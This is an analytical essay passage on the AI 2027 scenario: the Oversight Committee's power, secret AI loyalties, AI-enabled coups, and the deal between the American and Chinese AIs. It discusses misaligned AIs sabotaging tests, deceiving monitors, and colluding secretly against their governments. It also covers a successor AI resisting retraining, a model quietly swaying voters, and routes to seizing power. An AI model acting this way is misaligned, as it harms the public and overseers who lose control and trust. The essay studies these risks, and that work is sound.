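The merger also depends heavily on everyone agreeing quickly. Five chief executives have to give up their companies' main purpose within weeks, and one determined holdout could go to court. They have good reasons to accept, since the alternative is irrelevance. But if two or three refused, OpenBrain, which has already lost its lead, might get only a small part of the extra computing power while the courts decided.

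### Who gives the orders to an aligned AI

An AI that follows human orders needs a rule for whose orders to follow. In November, the Spec is vague about this but seems to put OpenBrain's management at the top. The executives and officials who now share the project begin to see how much power this wording could give someone, and a few fantasise about taking over the world.

An executive reasons that if the company waits, the President may decree that the AIs be loyal to him personally, so the company has to act first. The President reasons that nobody voted for the chief executive and that an executive order would restore democratic authority, with long-term arrangements to be settled later. Each can justify seizing power as a defence against the other, and both fears are reasonable. AI 2027 notes that people in the industry have worried about this for years. It cites an old email from Ilya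 Sutskever to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which Sutskever warned against creating a structure that would let one of them become a dictator if he chose to.

The quietest way to take power is through secret loyalties. A few executives and security staff could slip hidden instructions into the training so that the AIs appear to obey the company and the government while working for the group. The AIs would then build successors with the same loyalty. Once the army and the civil service depended on these AIs, the group would control both.

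Nobody tries to plant a secret loyalty in the AIs in 2027. Some of the people who could do it have scruples. Others fear that their accomplices will lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs will betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment researchers who are trying to save their lives. The strongest protection is the AIs' readable reasoning, because a method that exposes misaligned thoughts would also expose a secret loyalty. This protection weakens in February 2028, when humans can no longer follow Safer-3. From then on, Safer-2 has to notice any secret loyalty, and the people most likely to plant one can give orders to Safer-2.

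### The committee's rules

Because secret control is too risky, the ambitious members wait, and power has to pass through the official structure. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. It changes the Spec so that a project leader's orders override other staff's, and the committee's formally approved orders override any single leader's.

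Three further rules protect the members from each other. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The AIs must not help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs. Every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so no one can secretly ask a superintelligence how to get rid of another member.

These rules are a sensible safeguard against a lone plotter. If the president asks Safer-3 to make the next model loyal to him, it will refuse, and his rivals will see the request in the logs. But the rules don't protect against the committee as a whole, which can change the goals of future AIs however it likes if all the members approve. No outsider sees the logs.

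The sign-off rule may even make it harder to give power away. If it requires every member to agree, one member who likes the arrangement can block a change that would put Congress above the committee. Requiring only a simple majority would make that change easier, but would also make it easier for one faction to cut out another. AI 2027 doesn't specify which kind of agreement the rule requires.

The log rule also has an exception for consumer data, which the scenario treats as harmless because the public has no access to the most powerful models. But in May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller Safer-4 that is still superhuman. A member with an ordinary account could then get excellent advice in private, although colleagues with the full model would still get better advice.

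It's also unclear how much the committee, rather than the President, controls decisions about war and peace. In February 2028 Safer-3 sets out the options for dealing with China, and the President chooses the most aggressive one after consulting the committee and his advisers. By law he commands the armed forces, and in May the robot army is still much smaller than the human one. Until robots make up most of the country's military strength, he has more power than one vote among ten or twenty would give him. That advantage shrinks as the robots' share grows, because they take their orders through AIs whose highest authority is the committee.

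### The 2028 election

In March the Vice President is running to succeed the President, and voters mostly want AI to stop. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee's members support different candidates, and because the logs are shared, none can secretly help a favourite, so they have to decide openly what to allow. Some argue that a sitting government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies the people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to the government's opponents.

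The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access. Some members agree out of principle, and others because a colleague might otherwise tell the press. They also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if they picked the winner. This decision is the best evidence that the internal checks work, because a divided committee with open records behaves more fairly than many of its members would alone.

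The election is still less even than the parties' equal access suggests. When OpenBrain releases the smaller Safer-4 in May, it instructs the model to improve public sentiment around AI, without telling the public. AI is the main issue of the campaign, and the Vice President belongs to the administration that built it. He trails badly in March but leads by five points in September, after the treaty with China and a summer of better news. Both parties may get the same help with speeches, but only the Vice President's party benefits when a superhuman assistant makes millions of voters feel better about the government's record.

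In the slowdown ending, people at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control the AIs instead, and he answers that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November.

Because the vice president wins the election, the ending doesn't show how the committee would have treated a hostile president. The opposition candidate has few supporters on the committee and has promised to take away its authority. If its government seats belong to whoever holds the relevant offices, a new president could replace those officials, and an election could change who directs the AIs. If the members had refused to be replaced, the country would have learned in January 2029 that elections no longer decided who was in control.

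### China in 2030 and the world government

In 2029 life gets better for most people. Basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries, and everyone with a smartphone has a superintelligent adviser that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime. Billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest rank below the tiny group that controls the AIs.

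Around 2030, surprisingly large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them. The protests turn into a bloodless coup, aided by drones, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese AIs have been planning this for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and international disputes tend to end in America's favour. Countries then join a highly federal world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

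China's leaders lost the ability to resist their AI in 2028, when they let DeepCent-2 into their military and datacentres, but the loss becomes visible only with the protests and the coup. In 2029 China still looks like a great power, with a government, an army and nuclear weapons, yet its leaders cannot disperse a demonstration if their AI objects.

American leaders, by contrast, have known for some time that they could do this. In July 2028, Safer-4 accurately reports its dealings with DeepCent-2 to the White House, so the President knows that the Chinese AI is willing to betray its own government. At the time, the public in both countries is celebrating a peace treaty.

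The result fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton fairly well. The federal world government leaves many decisions to its members, but it has one agency at the highest level, and no country could threaten it after 2030. "American control" describes that agency only loosely, because a voter in Ohio may have no more say over the AIs than one in Shanghai, depending on what has happened to the committee.

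### How the committee could lose its power

AI 2027 raises this question in an appendix, "So who rules the future?", but doesn't answer it. In 2028 the committee has the hard power and mostly leaves democratic politics alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this can't last, because people will work out how much power the committee has. AI is so cheap by then that anyone should be able to have one investigate who runs the country. Once people know, they will demand the power back, and the committee must either surrender it or use the AIs to subvert democracy.

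If the Oversight Committee gives up power, this probably begins with a disagreement among its members. Some may prefer that many people share power, and they are well placed to bring this about. If others plot against democracy, these members can go to the press or to Congress, which would probably demand control of the AIs for itself.

Congress could do little against a united committee whose AIs run the government, the economy and the armed forces. It would have real influence if the committee were divided, because the AIs wouldn't all work for one side. An open fight may also change some members' minds, since few people want to defend the less democratic position in public.

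Control could then spread beyond Congress. Congress has several hundred members, so it is more likely than a committee of twenty to include enough people who care about outsiders to make a difference. If some members want to keep the power, others may be able to delay until the next election and let voters decide. Each step depends on the group in control being willing to share power with a larger group, or being too divided to refuse.

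### How a few people could rule permanently

The committee could also keep its power. Some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power, and some are ambitious enough to fight for it if they expect to win. They can purge colleagues who object, overrule them, or offer them a smaller share of power. Others may have committed crimes while rising to power and fear that a more open government with superintelligent investigators would uncover those crimes.

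Safer-4's successors also make seizing power easier than ever. Would-be dictators have usually had to risk their lives on plans that might fail. The committee can ask for a non-violent plan with an extremely low chance of failure. The same system has already managed a bloodless coup in China. The plan might even preserve elections, if the AI can shape public opinion so well that voters always choose what the committee wants.

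Another appendix, "Power grabs", describes how a person or group could use AI to seize power. In the simplest version, AI-run drones and robots that are loyal to one group and stronger than the human army carry out a military coup. In the slower, political version, a president replaces his subordinates with loyal AIs, or with people who do as the AIs tell them, and the entire executive branch begins to serve his agenda. Superintelligent advisers help him choose the right alliances and campaign strategy, while his competitors get no such advice or get advice that subtly harms them.

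Someone with formal control over the AIs can use it to gain secret control. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, he can order them to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this probably wouldn't be illegal, so training the AIs to obey the law would not prevent it. The committee's ban on unapproved changes to future AIs' goals stops an individual from doing this, but the committee itself still could.

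Such a regime could last indefinitely, because a dictator with loyal AIs doesn't need anyone who might turn on him, including the allies who helped him into power. For this reason Kokotajlo and colleagues call the committee "conditioners", C.S. Lewis' term in *The Abolition of Man* for a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. In the race ending, the conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart.

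None of this is inevitable, according to the same appendix. If developers can align an AI to a person, they can very likely align it to the rule of law. Military AIs could refuse to take part in coups, and in a genuine constitutional crisis they could leave the matter to human soldiers. Superintelligent political advice is safer when its principles are public, many groups have access to it, and many people monitor its use.

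The committee adopts part of this. It monitors its members, forbids secret changes to the AIs, and shares campaign advice between the two parties. But there is no sign that it places the law above its own orders or lets outsiders see what it does.

### Why 2028 is probably decisive

Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that the real struggle is over long before the public hears of it. Safer-4 is much better at politics than any statesman, so in 2028 it could already predict that the arrangement won't last and tell its users how a fight would end. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that the main contest most likely takes place that year, and that by 2030 every member probably knows whether their hold on power is secure.

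The reasoning is good but depends on the members asking. A question such as "could the executives push out the President?" goes into a log that everyone can read, so asking it may start the struggle it was about. A cautious committee could also agree to leave the subject alone. It does something like this in March 2028, when members ask Safer-3 whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but mostly avoid deciding. Still, avoiding the subject gets harder each month, because any member who fears that a colleague is planning something has a reason to plan first.

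"So who rules the future?" is in tension with the appendix that closes the scenario. It treats both outcomes as plausible, while the closing appendix lists "virtuous people winning power struggles" among the things the slowdown ending relies on. If the ending assumes that virtuous people win, the happy tone of the last pages makes sense, but the good outcome depends on the winners' character and could have gone the other way.

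The events of 2029 and 2030 fit better with the committee having kept its power. If its members had decided in 2028 to hand control to Congress, some of it should have moved by 2029. Instead, a tiny circle still controls the AIs, and the public's AIs won't discuss "certain topics" honestly. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that permanently keeping people from genuinely honest superintelligent AIs would count as subverting democracy. The 2029 restrictions may be temporary, or may cover only things like weapons. But if they also cover who controls the AIs, the main reason to expect the public to find out who is in control no longer holds.

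A committee that leaves democracy alone in 2028 has to make the same choice again in 2029 and 2030, with better AIs and less to fear from human soldiers, but it only has to decide to seize power once. This favours permanent rule unless the members accept binding limits on their power early, while Congress and the army could still enforce them.

### Comparing the committee with research on AI-enabled coups

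The scenario refers readers to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on this danger by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society even where the constitution doesn't require it, and that AI could end this dependence.

"AI-Enabled Coups" names three conditions that make a coup by a small group more likely: AIs openly loyal to a few leaders, AIs with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. The slowdown ending meets two of them. The revised Spec makes the AIs openly loyal to the committee. The merger gives the committee exclusive access by closing every other sizable American project, and the public gets only a smaller model with secret instructions. The ending guards well against secret loyalties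 until humans lose the ability to read the models' reasoning.

This makes the committee look more dangerous than its orderly rules suggest. It divides power among ten or twenty people, which is much better than giving it to one. But Davidson and colleagues want rules against helping with coups to bind everyone, including the project's leaders, and they want several groups to have access to strong AI. The slowdown ending has neither safeguard against a united committee. The merger was meant to protect America's lead over China, but it also removed the outsiders who could have stopped a coup at home.

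Kokotajlo's organisation returned to the problem in 2026. According to Axios, its plan for a slower path to superintelligence listed concentrated AI power among the dangers that more time would reduce.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority AI should have. Executives like these would fill half the seats on an Oversight Committee, so their views suggest what its members might want. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars. If an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational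 or even unethical.

Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Mills notes that Amodei has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

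Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

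This is mildly encouraging about how the committee might act. Executives who have publicly promised human control would find it embarrassing to defend a dictatorship, and that embarrassment might help make a divided committee give way to Congress. But Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry about a public and political backlash, which gives them a reason to make such promises whether or not they mean them. By 2029 in the slowdown ending, a backlash matters much less to people who control the AIs.

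Most of the argument was also about whether humans or machines should decide, and the slowdown ending is reassuring on that question. The chief executive checks most of his decisions with Safer-3, and AIs steer both sides at the summit with China, but if the alignment work succeeded, Safer-4 would stop when the committee told it to. A handful of people could satisfy Wang's and Altman's demands while ruling everyone else. The committee of 2028 would fail Amodei's stricter standard, because voters never chose most of its members and Congress cannot overrule them.

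## Testing the deal between the two AIs

In both endings, control ends up in one place because an American AI and a Chinese AI make a deal. If the deal failed, the race ending would leave two rival AIs, each with an army, and the slowdown ending would leave the committee facing a nuclear-armed state whose AI had not switched sides. A single centre of control in 2030 therefore depends on two superintelligences that don't trust each other making a deal that holds.

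### The two deals compared

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the new AI the same name in both endings, but the terms of the deals differ:

| Term | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Informal pact in early 2028, treaty in 2029 | July 2028 |
| American AI | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned |
| Chinese AI | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| What Washington knows of the real deal | Nothing | Everything |
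| What Beijing knows of the real deal | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the AIs get | A successor that has both sets of goals | Most of space and a free hand on Earth for Safer-4, the rest of space for DeepCent-2 |
| Task of Consensus-1 | To pursue both sets of goals | To enforce the treaty |
| Fate of the two old AIs | Consensus-1 replaces them | Unclear |

In the race ending, the AIs agree in early 2028 to support each other against humans, and nothing enforces this pact for about a year. Mutual blackmail could explain why it holds, since if either AI warned a government about the other, the other could do the same. The 2029 treaty is firmer because Consensus-1, which both AIs proposed, replaces them.

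The slowdown deal follows a failed attempt to warn China. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 designed, which China can run in its own datacentres. Older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it effectively runs security at those datacentres, and the talks make no progress.

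In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits deniably that it is completely misaligned, perhaps through euphemisms in its public writing that only another superintelligence would notice. It wants to keep accumulating power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded and that it will one day help Americans and their allies settle the universe.

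The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative power. In exchange for a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state. The Chinese government would never sign this, so the AIs draft a public peace treaty as a decoy, which gives both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce both agreements.

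The secret treaty allows a coup in Beijing, which the public one presumably doesn't. Since the coup goes ahead in 2030, the secret treaty must take precedence. Chinese inspectors could confirm that both countries were running the same AI without knowing which treaty it would enforce.

The White House agrees to the deal knowing everything the two AIs said, because Safer-4 reports the whole conversation. The deal gives a misaligned AI a permanent share of space, yet Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no debate about it. The committee's rules forbid the AIs to help with unapproved changes to the goals of future AIs. On a natural reading, this means the full committee must approve Consensus-1 before anyone builds it.

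### What the new chips can run

The slowdown ending is inconsistent about the new hardware. In July the AIs plan chips that can run only Consensus-1. In August the factories are converting to chips that can run only "treaty-compliant AIs", which could include many models.

Later events fit the August version better. Copies of Safer-4 help run the American government in October, and its successors advise the public in 2029. DeepCent-2 can still betray the Chinese state in 2030. If the new chips ran only Consensus-1, both older AIs would have had to run on a shrinking stock of old chips.

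Different people end up in control in the two versions. In the August version, Consensus-1 is something like a guard on every chip. Each side keeps its own AI, which may do anything the treaty allows, and the committee still commands Safer-4. In the July version, the committee would command very little, because the only powerful AI left would follow the treaty over any order.

Even in the August version, the committee has permanently given up some power. Consensus-1 puts the treaty above all future orders and resists retraining, so neither the committee nor a Congress that later wins control of the AIs can take back DeepCent-2's part of space. This limit is narrow, and no one else on Earth has as much power as the committee.

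### How the replacement works

An appendix to AI 2027 on coordination technology explains how two parties could bind themselves to a deal without trusting each other. They would first design a new superintelligence together, either to carry out a compromise between their interests, as in the race ending, or to always obey a treaty, as in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this impossible today but easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences. They argue that anyone who can align such an AI to a Spec can also align it to a treaty.

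The parties also design chips that run only approved AIs and show whether anyone has tampered with them. With ordinary chips, either side could reload its old AI as soon as the inspectors left.

Both countries then replace their chips in stages while international monitors watch. They move at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage by backing out. In the slowdown ending this takes several months, and the countries can replace their most important chips first, which discourages cheating early on.

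Once most of a country's computing runs the new AI, the country can hardly break the treaty. The AI is obliged to resist a breach, so a government that wanted to attack its rival would first have to win a civil war against its own datacentres and the forces they control. The AI would also search for any datacentres the country had hidden.

This process means neither party has to trust the other's promises, but both have to trust the AI they have built. Kokotajlo and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that it eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes AI agents as possible commitment devices, which make a promise believable by making it hard to break. It also warns that such commitments can leave people with no recourse when the stakes are high, and can help extortionists. Consensus-1 has the first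 fault by design, because nobody can correct a clause that its makers draft badly.

### How much replacement is enough?

In the appendix's example, one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete. That side then has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs the new AI, along with all of its rival's. A short calculation shows when this opposition would be enough to stop the defector. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats computing power as military force.

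Let the stronger side have 1 unit of computing and the weaker side *r* units, so that *r* is the weaker side's computing divided by the stronger's. Suppose both have replaced a fraction *f* of their chips. If the stronger side defects, it keeps 1 − *f* and faces *f* of its own chips plus all *r* of its rival's. It wins if

1 − *f* > *f* + *r*, which means *f* < (1 − *r*)/2.

For equal sides, *r* is 1 and the threshold is zero. Neither could expect to win an attack even before the replacement, and the first new chips make an attack a losing choice. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has 50% of the world's AI computing and DeepCent has 10%. That makes *r* 0.2 and the threshold 40%:

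| Share of chips replaced | Computing that still obeys the American side | Computing against it | If the American side defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 | It wins |
| 30% | 35 | 25 | It wins |
| 40% | 30 | 30 | Even |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | It loses |

The middle columns give percentages of the world's AI computing. The appendix's example of 30% would restrain only a side with at most two and a half times its rival's computing, so it would not restrain the Americans in the slowdown ending. In October 2028 the new chips are "a significant minority" of the total, so the American side might still have been able to win by defecting just before the election.

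AI 2027 gives no comparable figures for 2029 in the race ending. In August 2027, OpenBrain had twice as much computing power as DeepCent, which would put the threshold at 25%. If Agent-5 also controlled the rest of America's computing power by 2029, the ratio would be about seven to one and the threshold about 43%.

The threshold never rises above 50%, however weak the rival is, because past that point most of the stronger side's computing is working against it. DeepCent-2's main protection is therefore the new AI in American datacentres. DeepCent-2 also takes little extra risk by starting the process, because it is already outmatched five to one and its position improves with every chip the Americans replace, provided that the new AI obeys the treaty.

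The calculation also assumes that the new chips would be used to fight against an attacker. If they only refuse to join the attack, the stronger side wins as long as 1 − *f* is greater than *r*, which doubles the threshold in the slowdown ending to 80%. That is closer to the "supermajority" of chips that Kokotajlo and colleagues ask for, although they don't give a number.

A more serious weakness is that computing power is a poor measure of force in 2028. The robot armies are still small, and both countries have nuclear missiles that could destroy a datacentre whatever it was running. The thresholds are best read as a guide to which side the replacement restrains first.

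### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Political scientists have long asked why states go to war when both sides would gain from a settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Whatever the result, both sides would have been better off if they had agreed to it without fighting.

In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to fighting. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides shares *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>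 to war.

When one side is much stronger, the range of deals that both prefer to war shifts in its favor but doesn't disappear. If A had a 90% chance of winning and war cost each side $5, both would prefer any deal that gave A between $85 and $95. This answers the simplest form of the objection that Agent-5 is too strong to bargain with DeepCent-2.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a deal. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. If both parties in the example felt certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 and no division could satisfy them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to AI. Satellites can find a rival's datacentres, but it is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms they run or how capable the AIs are.

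The other reason is that the parties cannot commit themselves to keeping a deal. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace can hold only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined costs of war. In the $100 example, those costs are 40% of the prize. If each side would win 80% of the time when it attacked first and 20% when it was attacked, the advantage of striking first would be 60 points, more than the costs of war, and neither side could rely on any peaceful division.

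Commitment also fails when power is shifting. A declining state may attack now because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and the rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. China is in this position in December 2027. It fears that America's advantage in computing will produce an insurmountable lead, and it considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

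Superintelligence makes this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance above 50% that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold it to earlier treaties. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when a state's survival is at stake.

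Consensus-1 addresses this problem directly by removing the stronger side's ability to break the agreement. Fearon noted that a rising state can avoid a preventive war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In a footnote on disputes over strategic territory, he adds that war is possible only if even the smallest feasible transfer of land would abruptly change a state's chances of winning a war. The same reasoning may apply to chips, because replacing them a few per cent at a time shifts power gradually. Replacing them all overnight would be more dangerous, because one side could hold back at the last moment.

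Fearon also considers indivisible prizes as an explanation for war but finds it less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems. The resources of space are easy to divide anyway. A binding agreement matters especially in the slowdown ending, where one AI is aligned and the other isn't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that a mix of aligned and unaligned AIs can end in disaster unless they can reach stable, peaceful agreements.

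### How the AIs might divide space

Fearon's range contains many possible deals, and the AIs have to pick one. Kokotajlo and colleagues write only that the process resembles a game-theoretic calculation. The best-known rule for such a choice is the bargaining solution the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would expect without a deal.

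Gatlen supplies numbers for an example. If Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI fight, suppose there is a 50% chance that both are destroyed, a 40% chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10% chance that its rival does. Call the prize 100 units of resources, and assume that twice as many units are worth twice as much to each AI. Without a deal, Agent-5 expects 40 units and its rival 10, so a deal saves the remaining 50. Nash's rule divides the saving equally:

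- Agent-5 gets 40 + 25 = 65 units.
- DeepCent's AI gets 10 + 25 = 35 units.

The product of the gains is 25 × 25 = 625, and no other division gives a higher one.

Gatlen instead suggests an 80–20 split, which keeps the four-to-one ratio of the AIs' chances of victory. Its product is only 40 × 10 = 400, but both AIs would still prefer it to war. Nash's rule gives the weaker side more because it counts that side's ability to ruin the prize for both, as well as its chance of winning. DeepCent-2 would do well under this rule because it is deeply involved in the armed forces of a nuclear state, even though it probably can't defeat Safer-4.

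The same rule could explain the few extra per cent that DeepCent-2 gets for betraying China. Suppose the freedom to act as it likes in China is worth 10 units to Safer-4's side, and DeepCent-2 loses nothing by granting it, since it doesn't care about China. Nash's rule divides this gain equally too, so DeepCent-2 would receive 5 more units.

The division could then be hard to maintain while both AIs expand. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the share that goes to humans falls to a baseline level or below. DeepCent-2 would give humans nothing and could reinvest everything, while Safer-4 spends part of its share on people. Consensus-1 would have to keep DeepCent-2 within its borders for as long as both AIs keep growing.

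### Merging as an alternative to trading

In the race ending, the two AIs go beyond dividing resources and merge into one. Dai (2008) proposed this idea in *trade or merge?*. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts. They can also merge, which avoids some of those costs but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without that drawback.

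The two AIs would build a third one that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical scores of how much each AI wants each outcome. They would then give the new AI all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new AI only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying the code of an existing AI. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

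The race ending follows this plan closely. The slowdown ending is closer to a trade with a very strong enforcer. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, helps explain why Safer-4 doesn't merge. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. A merged AI couldn't both accept every correction from the committee and protect DeepCent-2's property from it.

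*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) doubts that merging would be so easy. Modern AIs may have no explicit utility functions to average, and reading each other's code may help them coordinate about as much as studying each other's MRI scans would help humans. A reply in the same discussion argues that AIs can merge without utility functions by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise.

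Gatlen thinks that even this would be very slow, because a model's values are tied to its whole architecture. He gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. In the race ending, roughly a year passes between the first pact and the treaty, so on his estimate the AIs would probably not finish in time.

But Agent-5 may not need to copy a full set of values into Consensus-1. Its one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, which has put off deciding what it wants. The AIs could similarly instruct Consensus-1 to protect and serve Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, and leave the details for later. They would still have to settle what happens when those two disagree.

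*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AIs to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, and that a superintelligence trained this way is unlikely to cooperate well with others who react to it. This description seems to fit Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, since both were trained by rewarding success at tasks. Merging might still suit such AIs, because they have to cooperate only until the successor is ready.

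### Could the weaker AI check the successor?

The most serious objection to the race ending's deal is that Agent-5 could cheat while designing Consensus-1. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where a buyer who can't recognise a bad car offers less for every car. If DeepCent-2 can't tell whether Agent-5 has sabotaged the design, it will demand more to make up for the risk, and Agent-5 may refuse.

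Earlier events in the story strongly support this objection. Agent-3 can't reliably check Agent-4, and Agent-5 easily deceives the older models that monitor it. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman and Agent-5 is well ahead, yet DeepCent-2 later has to approve a design that Agent-5 helped to write. The gap between the two AIs is smaller in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200 and DeepCent-1 by a factor of 150, so their successors may understand each other's work fairly well.

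DeepCent-2 may not need certainty. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that an agreement requires only enough verification, and that superhuman AIs could get it in ways that human institutions can't. They could jointly train a successor, inspect each other's weights or hold the weights in joint custody.

Gatlen's numbers show how much doubt DeepCent-2 might accept. War is worth 10 units to it, and an honest deal is worth 35 under Nash's rule. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, it should still take the deal unless the chance of sabotage is above 71%. With Gatlen's 80–20 split, the limit falls to 50%. These limits are generous enough that Agent-5 could cheat quite often without driving DeepCent-2 away.

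The parties could reduce the danger by dividing the work. DeepCent-2 could write the parts of Consensus-1 that set its goals, and Agent-5, which is better at finding flaws, could inspect them. They could also choose a simpler, less capable design that DeepCent-2 understands. That might be safe enough for an enforcer, but it would sacrifice more in the race ending, where Consensus-1 has to run everything.

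Gatlen proposes a lottery as another way to avoid blending values. The AIs would agree to delete Agent-5 with 20% probability and DeepCent's AI with 80% probability, and the survivor would take everything. They would still need a way to ensure that the loser was deleted and that neither could strike first. Gatlen admits that no third party more powerful than the AIs exists to enforce this.

Successful sabotage would change whose interests Consensus-1 serves, but Consensus-1 would still be the only AI in charge. The lottery would also leave a single AI in charge. For humans in the race ending, the difference might not matter much, since neither AI cares about their interests.

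### Hidden datacentres and human inspectors

Hidden chips are a smaller problem for the AIs than sabotage. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both countries to hide some datacentres. But AI research depends heavily on computing power, so a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power would do research only about 5% as fast, while the large monitored datacentres kept working. In the illustration above, the American side would have to hide 60% of its computing power to match its opponents after the rest had changed over. A small cluster could still be dangerous if it needed only one discovery, such as a new pathogen.

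A second appendix compares ways to verify an agreement. Spies can look for large training runs, but they may miss a well-guarded secret project. Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are switched off, but both countries would lose an enormous amount of useful computing. A third option is to put each chip in a secure box with a device that reports what the chip is doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could work if each country helps to design the devices and supervises their installation in the other. AI-powered lie detectors might also help, although politicians would have reasons to resist them.

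*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) shows what a treaty might require without help from superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

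Scher and colleagues believe that this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. But their inspectors have an easier task, because they have to find out how much training a country is doing, and the agreement would stop development before superintelligence exists. Consensus-1 also requires someone to determine what goals a superintelligence has. The human monitors in AI 2027 can check the chips, but they have to rely on their own AIs to check the goals. In the race ending both AIs are lying to them, and in the slowdown ending one is.

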